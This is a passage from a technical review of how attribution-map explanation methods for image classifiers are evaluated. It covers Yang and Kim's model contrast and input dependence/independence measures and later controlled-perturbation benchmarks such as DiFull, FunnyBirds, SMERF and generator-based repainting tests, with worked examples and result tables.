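Yang and Kim took 100 composites with dogs and 100 scenes without objects, and recorded the network's activations for each at a given layer. TCAV fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups, then takes the vector $v$ perpendicular to the boundary, which points towards "more dog". If $h_i$ is the layer's activations for image $i$, the TCAV score is the share of images for which a small step along $v$ raises the class score:

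$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\nabla_h S_c(h_i)\cdot v > 0\big]$$

They did this for several layers of ResNet50, dropped the scores that failed a significance test at the 1 per cent level, and averaged the rest. TCAV's MCS is the object classifier's score minus the scene classifier's score. The IDR can't be applied to TCAV because TCAV gives one number for a whole set of images. TCAV's lead over Grad-CAM means little, since TCAV's score is a share of images and Grad-CAM's is an average pixel score, although both lie between 0 and 1.

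The second set of MCS results comes from the scene classifiers trained at different commonalities. Yang and Kim subtracted the dog's average region score in the $k = 1$ network from its score in each of the others. The dog is a weaker clue at higher commonalities, so the difference should fall as $k$ rises. For each method, they correlated these differences with the accuracy each network lost on bamboo forests when the dog was removed.

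TCAV had the highest correlation, closely followed by Grad-CAM. The scores of the other methods changed much less, and guided backpropagation traced the dog's edges at every value of $k$.

A high correlation is fairly easy to get here because the networks fall into two groups. The loss of accuracy was between 14 and 21 percentage points for every $k$ up to 0.6, and between −1 and 2 points from 0.7 upwards. A method that gave one fixed score to the first six networks and zero to the other four would have a correlation of 0.97. The series can therefore show that a method separates networks that rely on the dog from networks that don't, but it is poor evidence that the method measures how much they rely on it.

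### A difference or a share

Li and colleagues objected that the MCS favours methods with large scores. Normalisation gives every map the same range, but not the same average. Grad-CAM produces broad bright patches, while a gradient map has a few very bright pixels and many faint ones. Their model contrast ratio (MCR) replaces the average score on the object with the share of the whole map's attribution that falls on it:

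$$\text{MCR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{\sum_p B_p M_p(f_o, x_i)}{\sum_p M_p(f_o, x_i)} - \frac{\sum_p B_p M_p(f_s, x_i)}{\sum_p M_p(f_s, x_i)}\right]$$

The printed formula has the object classifier in both terms, which would make every score zero, but the paper's description makes the intention clear. The ratio can reach the reported values only if the numerator is the total attribution on the object, not the average defined elsewhere in the paper.

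Suppose a dog covers 20 pixels of a 100-pixel attribution map. For the object classifier, a coarse method gives the dog's pixels an average attribution of 0.8 and the other pixels 0.2. For the scene classifier, it gives both regions an average of 0.3. Its MCS is therefore 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The dog receives 50% of the total attribution for the object classifier and 20% for the scene classifier, so the MCR is 0.3. A sharper method gives the dog's pixels an average of 0.08 and the other pixels 0.005 for the object classifier, and 0.02 and 0.045 for the scene classifier. Its MCS is only 0.06, but the dog's shares are 80% and 10%, so its MCR is 0.7.

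The choice changed the rankings on the larger dataset:

| Attribution method | MCS, ResNet50 | MCS, VGG16 | MCR, ResNet50 | MCR, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.310 | 0.666 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.024 | 0.051 | 0.301 | 0.630 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.046 | 0.048 | 0.285 | 0.633 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.320 | 0.205 | 0.693 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.268 | 0.231 | 0.653 | 0.774 |

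Grad-CAM fell from first place to last on ResNet50, which Li and colleagues blame on its coarse grid. It came second on VGG16, where the grid is finer.

The MCR therefore corrects for scale but also penalises low resolution, which is a separate problem from ignoring the classifier. Dividing the object's average score for the object classifier by its average score for the scene classifier would correct for scale alone. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM ranks third of five methods by this ratio: 11.7 for contrastive excitation backpropagation, 4.7 for the plain gradient, 2.9 for Grad-CAM, 2.6 for integrated gradients and 1.9 for guided backpropagation.

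### A patch that leaves the output unchanged

The input independence rate (IIR) needs neither the composites nor a second classifier. Yang and Kim ran it on a network trained on scenes without objects, but it works on any image classifier that allows access to its gradients. Given an image $x$, a computer searches for a patch $\delta$ that alters the picture a lot and the output hardly at all:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\big[\,D(\delta) - \eta_1 L(\delta) + \mathcal{R}(\delta)\,\big]$$

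Here $D(\delta)$ is the Euclidean distance between the network's scores for all classes with and without the patch, and $L(\delta)$ is the size of the patch, measured by its Euclidean norm. The first term keeps the scores close to their original values. The second rewards a large patch, because otherwise the best solution would be no patch. Yang and Kim set its weight $\eta_1$ to 0.01 and found that the choice mattered little. The last term, $\mathcal{R}(\delta)$, keeps pixel values within the valid range and confines the changes to one region.

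The search starts from the pixels of a dog and stays close to them, so the result still looks like a dog. In one example, the class scores moved by a distance of 0.2, or 0.6 per cent of the original score vector's length of 31.9. This percentage slightly understates the change, because adding the same number to every class score would lengthen the vector without affecting any probability. More directly, a movement of 0.2 can change the gap between two class scores by at most $0.2\sqrt{2} \approx 0.28$, which multiplies the odds between those classes by no more than 1.33, a negligible change for a confident prediction.

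With $g$ again the region score, the IIR is the share of images in which it changes by less than a threshold $t$:

$$\text{IIR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\frac{|g(x_i+\delta_i) - g(x_i)|}{g(x_i)} < t\right]$$

Yang and Kim set the threshold $t$ at 10 per cent. A region whose score goes from 0.40 to 0.43 passes, while one that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 fails, even though the second change is too small to notice. This penalizes methods that give most of the image scores near zero, and the relative change is undefined if the region's original score is exactly zero, as it can be with Grad-CAM. When Yang and Kim averaged the relative changes over 100 images instead of applying a threshold, the methods ranked in roughly the same order.

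All methods except Grad-CAM and the plain gradient failed on over 80 per cent of the images. The dog stood out in the sample maps from integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Yang and Kim suspected that multiplying by the image was partly the cause, and questioned this common practice. Li and colleagues left the IIR out of their larger study because they regarded it as an extension of the usual stability tests, which add slight noise to an image and check that the map stays much the same.

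### Why attribution should fall in one test and stay level in the other

Both the IDR and the IIR add a dog to a scene, but they expect different responses:

| Measure | What changes | Expected attribution in the region | Result for a map with the same positive score everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model contrast score | The classifier, from scene to object | Higher | 0 (worst expected result) |
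| Input dependence rate | The image gains an object that the classifier learned to disregard | Lower | 0% (fails) |
| Input independence rate | The image gains a patch that preserves the output | Within 10% | 100% (passes) |

The two tests differ in their expected result because the class score changes differently. By the same grey-patch calculation as before, the difference in contribution between two versions of a region equals the difference in class score between the two images. In the IDR, the score is usually higher without the object, so attribution should fall when the object is added. In the IIR, the images are constructed to have nearly equal scores, so the contributions are nearly equal too.

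The patch can still matter to the prediction when it contributes only as much as the pixels it covers. Yang and Kim describe it as having no functionality, and the PyPI page calls it "functionally insignificant". But if the patch hides bamboo that the network was using, the search has to tune the dog's pixels until they support "bamboo forest" about as strongly as the bamboo did. A map that highlighted the bamboo should then highlight the dog just as brightly. The IIR measures only whether the attribution stays the same, so a method can have a high IIR even if its maps highlight dogs.

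Yang and Kim explain the contrast through gradients instead. Training with the object in every scene class makes the network's gradient small on the object's pixels. The search for a patch keeps the network fixed and moves the image at right angles to the gradient, so the gradient should stay the same. That reasoning is only safe for very small steps, and adding the dog is a large one. For example, the function $f(u) = u^2(3-u)$ is 0 at both $u = 0$ and $u = 3$, but its slope is 0 at the first point and −9 at the second. A sensitivity map could therefore be right to change even when the output doesn't.

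*Rethinking Robustness* (2025), a paper on stability tests, calls for measures that separate the weaknesses of an attribution method from those of the network, because a poor score may come from an accurate explanation of a badly trained model. The IIR handles the simplest case, in which the map changes because the network changed its answer. It can't rule out that the network gives the same answer for a different reason.

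### The plain gradient on all three

Yang and Kim use the plain gradient, which had a high IDR and IIR but a low MCS, to show that their measures are complementary.

Doing well on both the IDR and the IIR is better evidence that an attribution method tracks the network than doing well on either alone. An edge detector receives much the same input in both tests, a dog pasted into a landscape, so it can't lower the dog's attribution in one test and leave it unchanged in the other. The gradient's attributions did change differently in the two tests, which suggests that they were tracking the network. This isn't conclusive, because the tests used different networks and the optimised dogs differ somewhat from the cut-outs.

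The gradient's low MCS seems to be partly due to scale. In the 2020 study, Grad-CAM's MCS on ResNet50 was seven times the gradient's, but the gradient had the larger proportional rise on both ResNet50 and VGG16. SmoothGrad's better MCS fits this explanation, because averaging many noisy maps probably softens the few extreme pixels that set the scale, which would raise all the other scores after normalisation.

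Scale can't fully explain the gradient's weaker performance, because correlations ignore scale and the gradient's correlation with the loss of accuracy across the commonality series was also lower than Grad-CAM's. This is a weakness when comparing two networks, but it matters less when checking whether a single map highlights something useless.

### How often measures disagree

The measures also disagree for methods other than the gradient. On both of Li and colleagues' networks, contrastive excitation backpropagation had the worst IDR and the best MCR. Across their five methods, the rank correlation between the IDR and the MCS was 0.2 on ResNet50 and −0.5 on VGG16. Between the IDR and the MCR, it was −0.4 and −0.7, respectively. With only five methods, any one of these correlations could be due to chance, but none is evidence that one measure could replace another.

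Larger comparisons of other measures have found similar results. Most of these comparisons concern faithfulness measures, which test whether altering parts of the input changes the output as the map predicts. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, found correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 between one such measure and several others, but two measures correlated with none of the rest. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, SmoothGrad had the best average rank for locating objects, RISE for stability and LIME for concentration.

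Even measures of the same property can disagree. When that study replaced the pointing game with the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM's score on the transformer Swin-B fell from 100 to 51 per cent. On the new measure, VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies under added noise, equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 methods on 20 measures and tested whether the measures agreed on each method's rank more closely than random rankings would. For four methods, including gradient times input, the measures agreed this closely in only about 27 per cent of cases, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance. For three others, including Kernel SHAP, they did so in a large majority of cases. The choice of measure therefore affects some methods' ranks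 more than others.

In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (2024), Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues found low correlations between most measures on eight datasets, and the measures often ranked the methods differently from one image to the next. They left out Yang and Kim's measures because those are tied to a particular dataset, which is true of the MCS and the IDR but not of the IIR.

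Some of this disagreement is noise. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, faithfulness correlation, a popular measure, scored every method close to zero, with no statistically significant difference between them ($p = 0.57$). In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues included three fake methods among the real ones: random pixels, an edge filter and a fixed blob in the centre. No faithfulness measure consistently ranked all three badly, and two measures ranked random pixels well on ResNet50. Results from a measure that can't reject random pixels are weak evidence against any other measure.

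But perfectly accurate measures can disagree too. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common criteria can each reverse the ranking given by either of the others. Two of them are easy to illustrate. Sufficiency checks how much of the class probability survives when only the highlighted features remain, and comprehensiveness checks how much is lost when they are removed. Imagine a classifier that recognises cats by either eye and by fur:

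| Features visible | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|
| Both eyes and fur | 0.9 |
| One eye and fur | 0.9 |
| Both eyes | 0.8 |
| One eye | 0.8 |
| Fur | 0.5 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations differently without any measurement error. An explanation that highlights one eye scores better on sufficiency, because that eye alone keeps the probability at 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the fur. An explanation that highlights the fur scores better on comprehensiveness, because removing the fur lowers the probability by 0.1, while removing one eye doesn't change it.

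Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the word "faithful" leaves open what an explanation is supposed to show about the model, which comparisons test that, and how to combine the results. Their formal framework covers tests that hold the model fixed, so it does not cover the MCS, but Yang and Kim made the same kinds of choice. They compared two networks or two images, looked for a rise, a fall or no change, and reported an average difference or a share of images. An auditor who suspects that a new version of a network has started to rely on a watermark needs the comparison between networks, and a high IDR would not help much.

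## Later tests built on controlled changes to images

Since 2021, researchers have built several tests that, like the IDR, change an image in a known way and check whether the attribution map responds as it should. Each test avoids a weakness of the IDR but has drawbacks of its own.

### Regions that cannot affect the output

Balanced training makes the pasted object uninformative about the scene, but the trained network might still use it. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) removed this doubt with a test called DiFull. It arranges four photographs in a two-by-two grid and modifies the network to process each one separately, with its own output layer. The class score for the top-left photograph therefore can't depend on the other three, so any attribution to them must be an error.

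If $A^+(p)$ is the positive attribution on pixel $p$, the score for photograph $x_i$ is the share of all positive attribution that falls on it:

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

A perfect map scores 1, and a map that spreads its attribution evenly scores 0.25. Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps per method on two convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet18. They put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners to detect methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

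Grad-CAM made this mistake because it averages the gradient over the whole grid, which discards the information about where the gradient came from. Suppose a feature map has the value 5 on two dogs, one in the top-left corner and one in another corner, and the gradient of the top-left score is 0.4 in the top-left quarter and 0 elsewhere. The average gradient is 0.1, so both dogs get an attribution of 0.5, although only the top-left dog can affect the score. Layer-CAM, a variant without the averaging, doesn't have this problem. The IDR is unlikely to expose this error because it adds a dog to a bamboo forest rather than a second copy of something already in the image.

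The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation scored close to 1, which was almost guaranteed because a pixel with no connection to a score has zero gradient whatever the network has learned. DiFull can therefore detect some definite errors but can't rank the methods that avoid them. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't test which pixels matter inside the correct photograph.

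They also pointed out that Grad-CAM normally explains only the last part of the network, which is easier than explaining all of it. On ordinary grids, where every photograph can affect the output, integrated gradients located the right photograph poorly when applied to the pixels, but did about as well as Grad-CAM when applied to the final convolutional layer. Some of Grad-CAM's lead over integrated gradients on the IDR may also come from explaining only the last part of the network.

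### From direction to order of importance

The IDR checks only whether attribution falls, not whether a map distinguishes large effects from small ones. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests this with computer-rendered birds. Each of its 50 invented species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. A program can draw the same bird in the same scene without its beak, leaving no hole or grey patch. Some birds in the 50,000 training images also lack parts, so incomplete birds are familiar to the network. Since such a bird may fit several species, training treats every matching species as correct.

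For each of 500 test images, Hesse and colleagues removed one part at a time and recorded how much the class score dropped. They also added up the attribution on each part of the complete bird. If $\rho_n$ is the Spearman correlation between the five drops and the five attributions for image $n$, the single deletion score is

$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

A score of 1 means that the map always ranks the parts correctly, and 0.5 means no correlation. Here is an example for one bird:

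| Part | Drop in class score | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 5 | 0.30 |
| Wings | 4 | 0.40 |
| Tail | 3 | 0.10 |
| Feet | 2 | 0.15 |
| Eyes | 1 | 0.05 |

The map's ranking swaps the beak with the wings and the tail with the feet, which gives a correlation of 0.8 and therefore a score of 0.9. This score would be the same if removing the beak lowered the class score by 50 instead of 5, because a rank correlation uses only the order. FunnyBirds therefore tests more than the IDR does, but not whether the map assigns the right amount of importance to each part.

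Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. The methods tended to identify the important parts, but all ranked them poorly. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, a later paper by the same team, reported scores of 0.587 for integrated gradients, 0.555 for Grad-CAM and 0.517 for the absolute value of the plain gradient.

If a method's attributions were unrelated to the drops, the correlation over five parts would have a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging over 500 images gives the single deletion score a standard error of about 0.011. The gradient had the best IDR in 2020, but its result here is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, so it may have done no better than chance.

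FunnyBirds also includes a test for false positives that, unlike the IDR, measures importance separately for each image. Hesse and colleagues removed each bird part and background object in turn and called it unimportant if the class score dropped by less than 5 per cent. They then counted how many of the unimportant items the explanation had marked as important.

Removing one part at a time can make important parts look unimportant. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a species, removing either one changes little. Hesse and colleagues accept this simplification because an attribution map also gives each part its own score. The bird images are also much simpler than real photographs. The team tried realistic backgrounds and textures, but the networks learned to ignore them and the results hardly changed.

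### Making deletions familiar

The IDR's scene classifier was fine-tuned only on scenes that contained an object. In 2024, the FunnyBirds team addressed a similar problem for ordinary photographs by including altered images in the training. For their in-domain single deletion score, they divided each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches and fine-tuned the networks on a mix of images, half of them complete and half with one random patch blanked out. They then deleted each patch in turn and correlated the 16 drops in class score with the attribution on the 16 patches.

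The position of the blank patch is random, so it reveals nothing about the class. A hole cut along a bird's outline would still show the bird's shape.

Fine-tuning a ResNet50 took about seven hours and raised its accuracy on complete photographs slightly, from 76.1 to 76.9 per cent. When the team deleted the most damaging patch from each photograph, accuracy was 41.9 per cent before fine-tuning and 54.0 per cent afterwards. Fine-tuning reduced the drop in accuracy from deletion by about a third, so a good part of the original drop probably came from the unfamiliar hole rather than the missing content.

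The table compares average rank correlations for ResNet50. I have converted the FunnyBirds scores to the same scale, on which 0 means no correlation.

| Attribution method | FunnyBirds | Photographs, before fine-tuning | Photographs, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, uniform noise baseline | 0.124 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.110 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.174 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
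| RISE | 0.152 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Plain gradient, absolute value | 0.034 | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Gradient times input | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Grad-CAM scored highest before fine-tuning, but its score fell by almost a third afterwards, and integrated gradients with a noise baseline overtook it. The rankings of all the methods before and after fine-tuning still had a correlation of 0.89, so deletions unfamiliar to the model had changed the order only modestly.

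All these correlations are low, but high ones are possible on this test. BagNet, a network that classifies small patches separately and combines the results linearly, scored 0.797 with its own built-in maps. Its decisions are close to a sum of local evidence, which an attribution map can describe. Other networks combine evidence from different regions, and perhaps no map with one number per pixel can describe that well. BagNet's simplicity makes it less accurate, at 68.4 per cent.

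A drawback of the method is that the maps explain the fine-tuned network instead of the original. The two versions of ResNet50 were similar, differing by an average of 0.049 in the probability they gave the correct class, compared with 0.133 between ResNet50 and VGG16. The score also can't assess detail within a patch. With 64 smaller patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to rank well.

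Even when a network is familiar with deletions, it may reach its answer in a different way. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that deletion tests check the output for the altered image but not whether the same internal computation produced it. Older versions of these tests remain in use. *Learn to Rank* (2026) evaluates its new attribution method by replacing parts of photographs with black, the average colour or a blur.

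### Rules that involve several objects

In the IDR's dataset, the scene always matters and the object never should. A real classifier may follow a rule in which one object determines whether another one counts. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built a test called SMERF for such cases. (Joon Sik Kim is not the Been Kim who worked on the IDR.)

Their images are black, 64 by 64 pixels, with up to three white objects in random places: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. They trained networks on seven different rules. Two of the rules depend on one object, such as "answer 1 if the large box is present". The other five involve several objects, and one of them works like this:

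| Small box | Rule for the answer |
|---|---|
| Present | 1 if the large box is present, 0 if not |
| Absent | 1 for the letter B, 0 for the letter A |

The large box decides the answer in some images and is irrelevant in others, so a single level of commonality can't describe its importance. Before looking at any maps, Kim and colleagues checked that each network followed its rule on new images with every combination of objects.

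They counted a map as successful if more than half of its attribution fell on the relevant objects. Under the one-object rules, most of the ten methods succeeded on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation didn't. Under the other five rules, a few methods, including integrated gradients, still narrowly succeeded on average. But only a version of layer-wise relevance propagation succeeded with every combination of objects under any of these five rules, and it did so only on the rule that requires both boxes. On a second measure, the overlap between the brightest pixels and the relevant objects, no method reached the threshold of 0.5 under any of the five rules.

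The gradient fails on SMERF even under the simplest rules, yet its IDR is near-perfect. SMERF's main measure includes attribution on the background, whereas the IDR requires only that attribution fall in one region. A noisy map that puts some attribution everywhere can therefore do well on the IDR and badly on SMERF, which fits the suspicion that noise helps the gradient on the IDR.

One comparison in SMERF resembles the IDR's image pairs. Under the one-object rules, every method put less of its attribution on the relevant object when an irrelevant one was also present. Part of the attribution moved to the irrelevant object, even though the network's rule was the same. But the IDR would be unsuitable for these images because the black background behind the irrelevant object is just as irrelevant.

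When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the results got worse. Every method scored far below the threshold on its worst combination of objects, even under the one-object rules.

SMERF can't fully test outputs that depend on something being absent. Under the rule that requires both boxes, the network outputs 0 for an image with no boxes, but the image has no object for a map to highlight. The seven rules are also a small sample, and nobody knows which of them resembles the reasoning of a real classifier.

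### Objects made by image generators

A pasted cut-out has a sharp outline and may look out of place. An image generator can blend a new object into a photograph, as in the test that Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, proposed:

1. Compute the attribution map for a photograph and reduce it to one score per 16-by-16-pixel patch.
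2. Erase the highest-scoring patches, between 10 and 50 per cent of the image.
3. Ask the generator Stable Diffusion to fill the gap, using the classifier's second choice of class as the prompt.
4. If the classifier doesn't switch to that class, give the map a score of 0.
5. If it does, compute a new map for that class. The score is the share of its top patches that either lie in the repainted area or were already top patches for that class in the original photograph.

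Suppose the classifier's first choice is "wolf" and its second is "husky". The generator paints husky features over the patches that supposedly led to the "wolf" label, and the classifier switches to "husky". If 16 of the new map's top 20 patches meet the condition in step 5, the score is 0.8. Unlike the IDR, which checks whether attribution falls when something that shouldn't matter is added, this test checks whether attribution follows an addition that should matter.

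Deleting, blurring or averaging the pixels often failed to separate real attribution methods from random maps, whereas repainting separated them clearly. On convolutional networks, the older tests ranked SmoothGrad first, but repainting favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method. Cohen and colleagues suspect that removing the scattered pixels SmoothGrad highlights leaves holes that confuse the classifier, whether or not those pixels mattered. The repainting ranking was also closer to people's preferences, but that is weak evidence of faithfulness because a sensible-looking map can easily mislead.

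A weakness of step 5 is that it uses the attribution method under test to check that method's own result. A method that highlights any prominent new object would score well on this step even if it ignored the classifier. The test also works only for classes that Stable Diffusion can draw. Cohen and colleagues stop at 50 per cent because beyond that the generator often just adds another object.

Generators can also change more of a picture than the user asked them to. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of AI-generated photographs in online product reviews. They collected 368 photographs, each with an edited version and a mask of the area that the editing tool was supposed to change. OpenAI's gpt-image-2 had inserted an object in 183 of them, and in these a median of 34.5 per cent of the changed area was outside the mask. The median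 was 1.1 per cent for Flux and 0.2 per cent for Bria, two tools that repainted part of the picture.

Changes outside the mask would be a serious problem for the IDR, because the two images in a pair should differ only in the masked region. Copying only that region from the edited image into the original would fix this, though it might bring back a visible edge.

To test attribution maps, Kuturin and colleagues blurred the most highlighted areas of the edited photographs and checked whether the detector's score fell more than when they selected the areas using a random map. They also describe a cleaner method, restoring the pixels of the original photograph, but all their reported results use blurring or, as a check, replacing the areas with the average colour.

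On 200 edited photographs, 12 of the 17 maps did better than a random one. RISE and occlusion had the largest advantages, and no variant of Grad-CAM had a clear one. Occlusion itself works by blurring patches, so this test may favour it. With an earlier detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, none of the maps beat a random one. The edits hardly changed that detector's score, so the maps had little to explain. The results of comparing attribution methods on one network may therefore reflect the network more than the methods.

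Location alone was a poor test, because a simple edge detector put its brightest point inside the edited area more often than occlusion did (65 per cent of photographs against 60.5 per cent). Cohen and colleagues' approach wouldn't help either, because repainting with a generator would add the same traces that the detector is meant to find.

### How much of the input to replace

A well-matched replacement can still produce a misleading result if it covers too little of the input. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, examined two networks that estimate ejection fraction from ultrasound clips of the heart. Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The networks were VideoMAE, a video transformer, and R(2+1)D, a convolutional network. Each clip has 32 frames, and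 experts had traced the ventricle in two of them.

A black patch could itself affect the prediction, so Han and Kim filled the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the ultrasound image. This destroys its structure but keeps a realistic mix of brightness. They did the same to an equally large control region. If $E_0$ is the original prediction, $E_v$ the prediction without the ventricle and $E_c$ the prediction without the control region, the network's dependence on the ventricle is

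$$u = |E_v - E_0| - |E_c - E_0|$$

Replacing the ventricle in all 32 frames moved the transformer's prediction twice as much as replacing the control region. The first version of the test replaced the ventricle only in the two traced frames, and the prediction moved by 0.0173, compared with 0.0182 for the control region. The network seemed not to use the ventricle at all, but the 30 intact frames were enough for it to recover.

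Something similar can happen in a single photograph. If bamboo fills the scene, an added dog hides only part of it, so the class score may hardly change even if the network relies heavily on bamboo. A small change therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores bamboo.

Han and Kim also compared dependence with the usual way of judging medical attribution maps, which is how well they overlap with the expert's tracing:

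| Network and patients | Overlap, relative to random maps | Effect of replacing the ventricle, relative to the control |
|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, adults | 3.55 | 2.0 |
| R(2+1)D, adults | 4.20 | 6.0 |
| R(2+1)D, children | 4.71 | 3.4 |

On the adults' scans, the two networks' overlap scores differed by 18 per cent, while the effects of replacing the ventricle differed by a factor of three. The children's scans had the highest overlap, but replacing the ventricle had a much smaller effect on them than on the adults' scans with the same type of network. The two networks are hard to compare fairly because Han and Kim used Grad-CAM for one and a transformer-specific method for the other.

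Han and Kim also tested whether overlap could identify the individual scans in which a network depended most on the ventricle. The area under the ROC curve was 0.52 for the transformer, barely better than guessing, and 0.67 for the convolutional network on adults. Noise in the replacements is unlikely to explain these results, because the estimated reliability was between 0.90 and 0.98 when Han and Kim repeated the replacements with new random pixels and control regions.

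Their replacement test can still underestimate what a network uses. For example, a network that estimated the ventricle's size from the surrounding heart muscle would seem not to depend on the ventricle.
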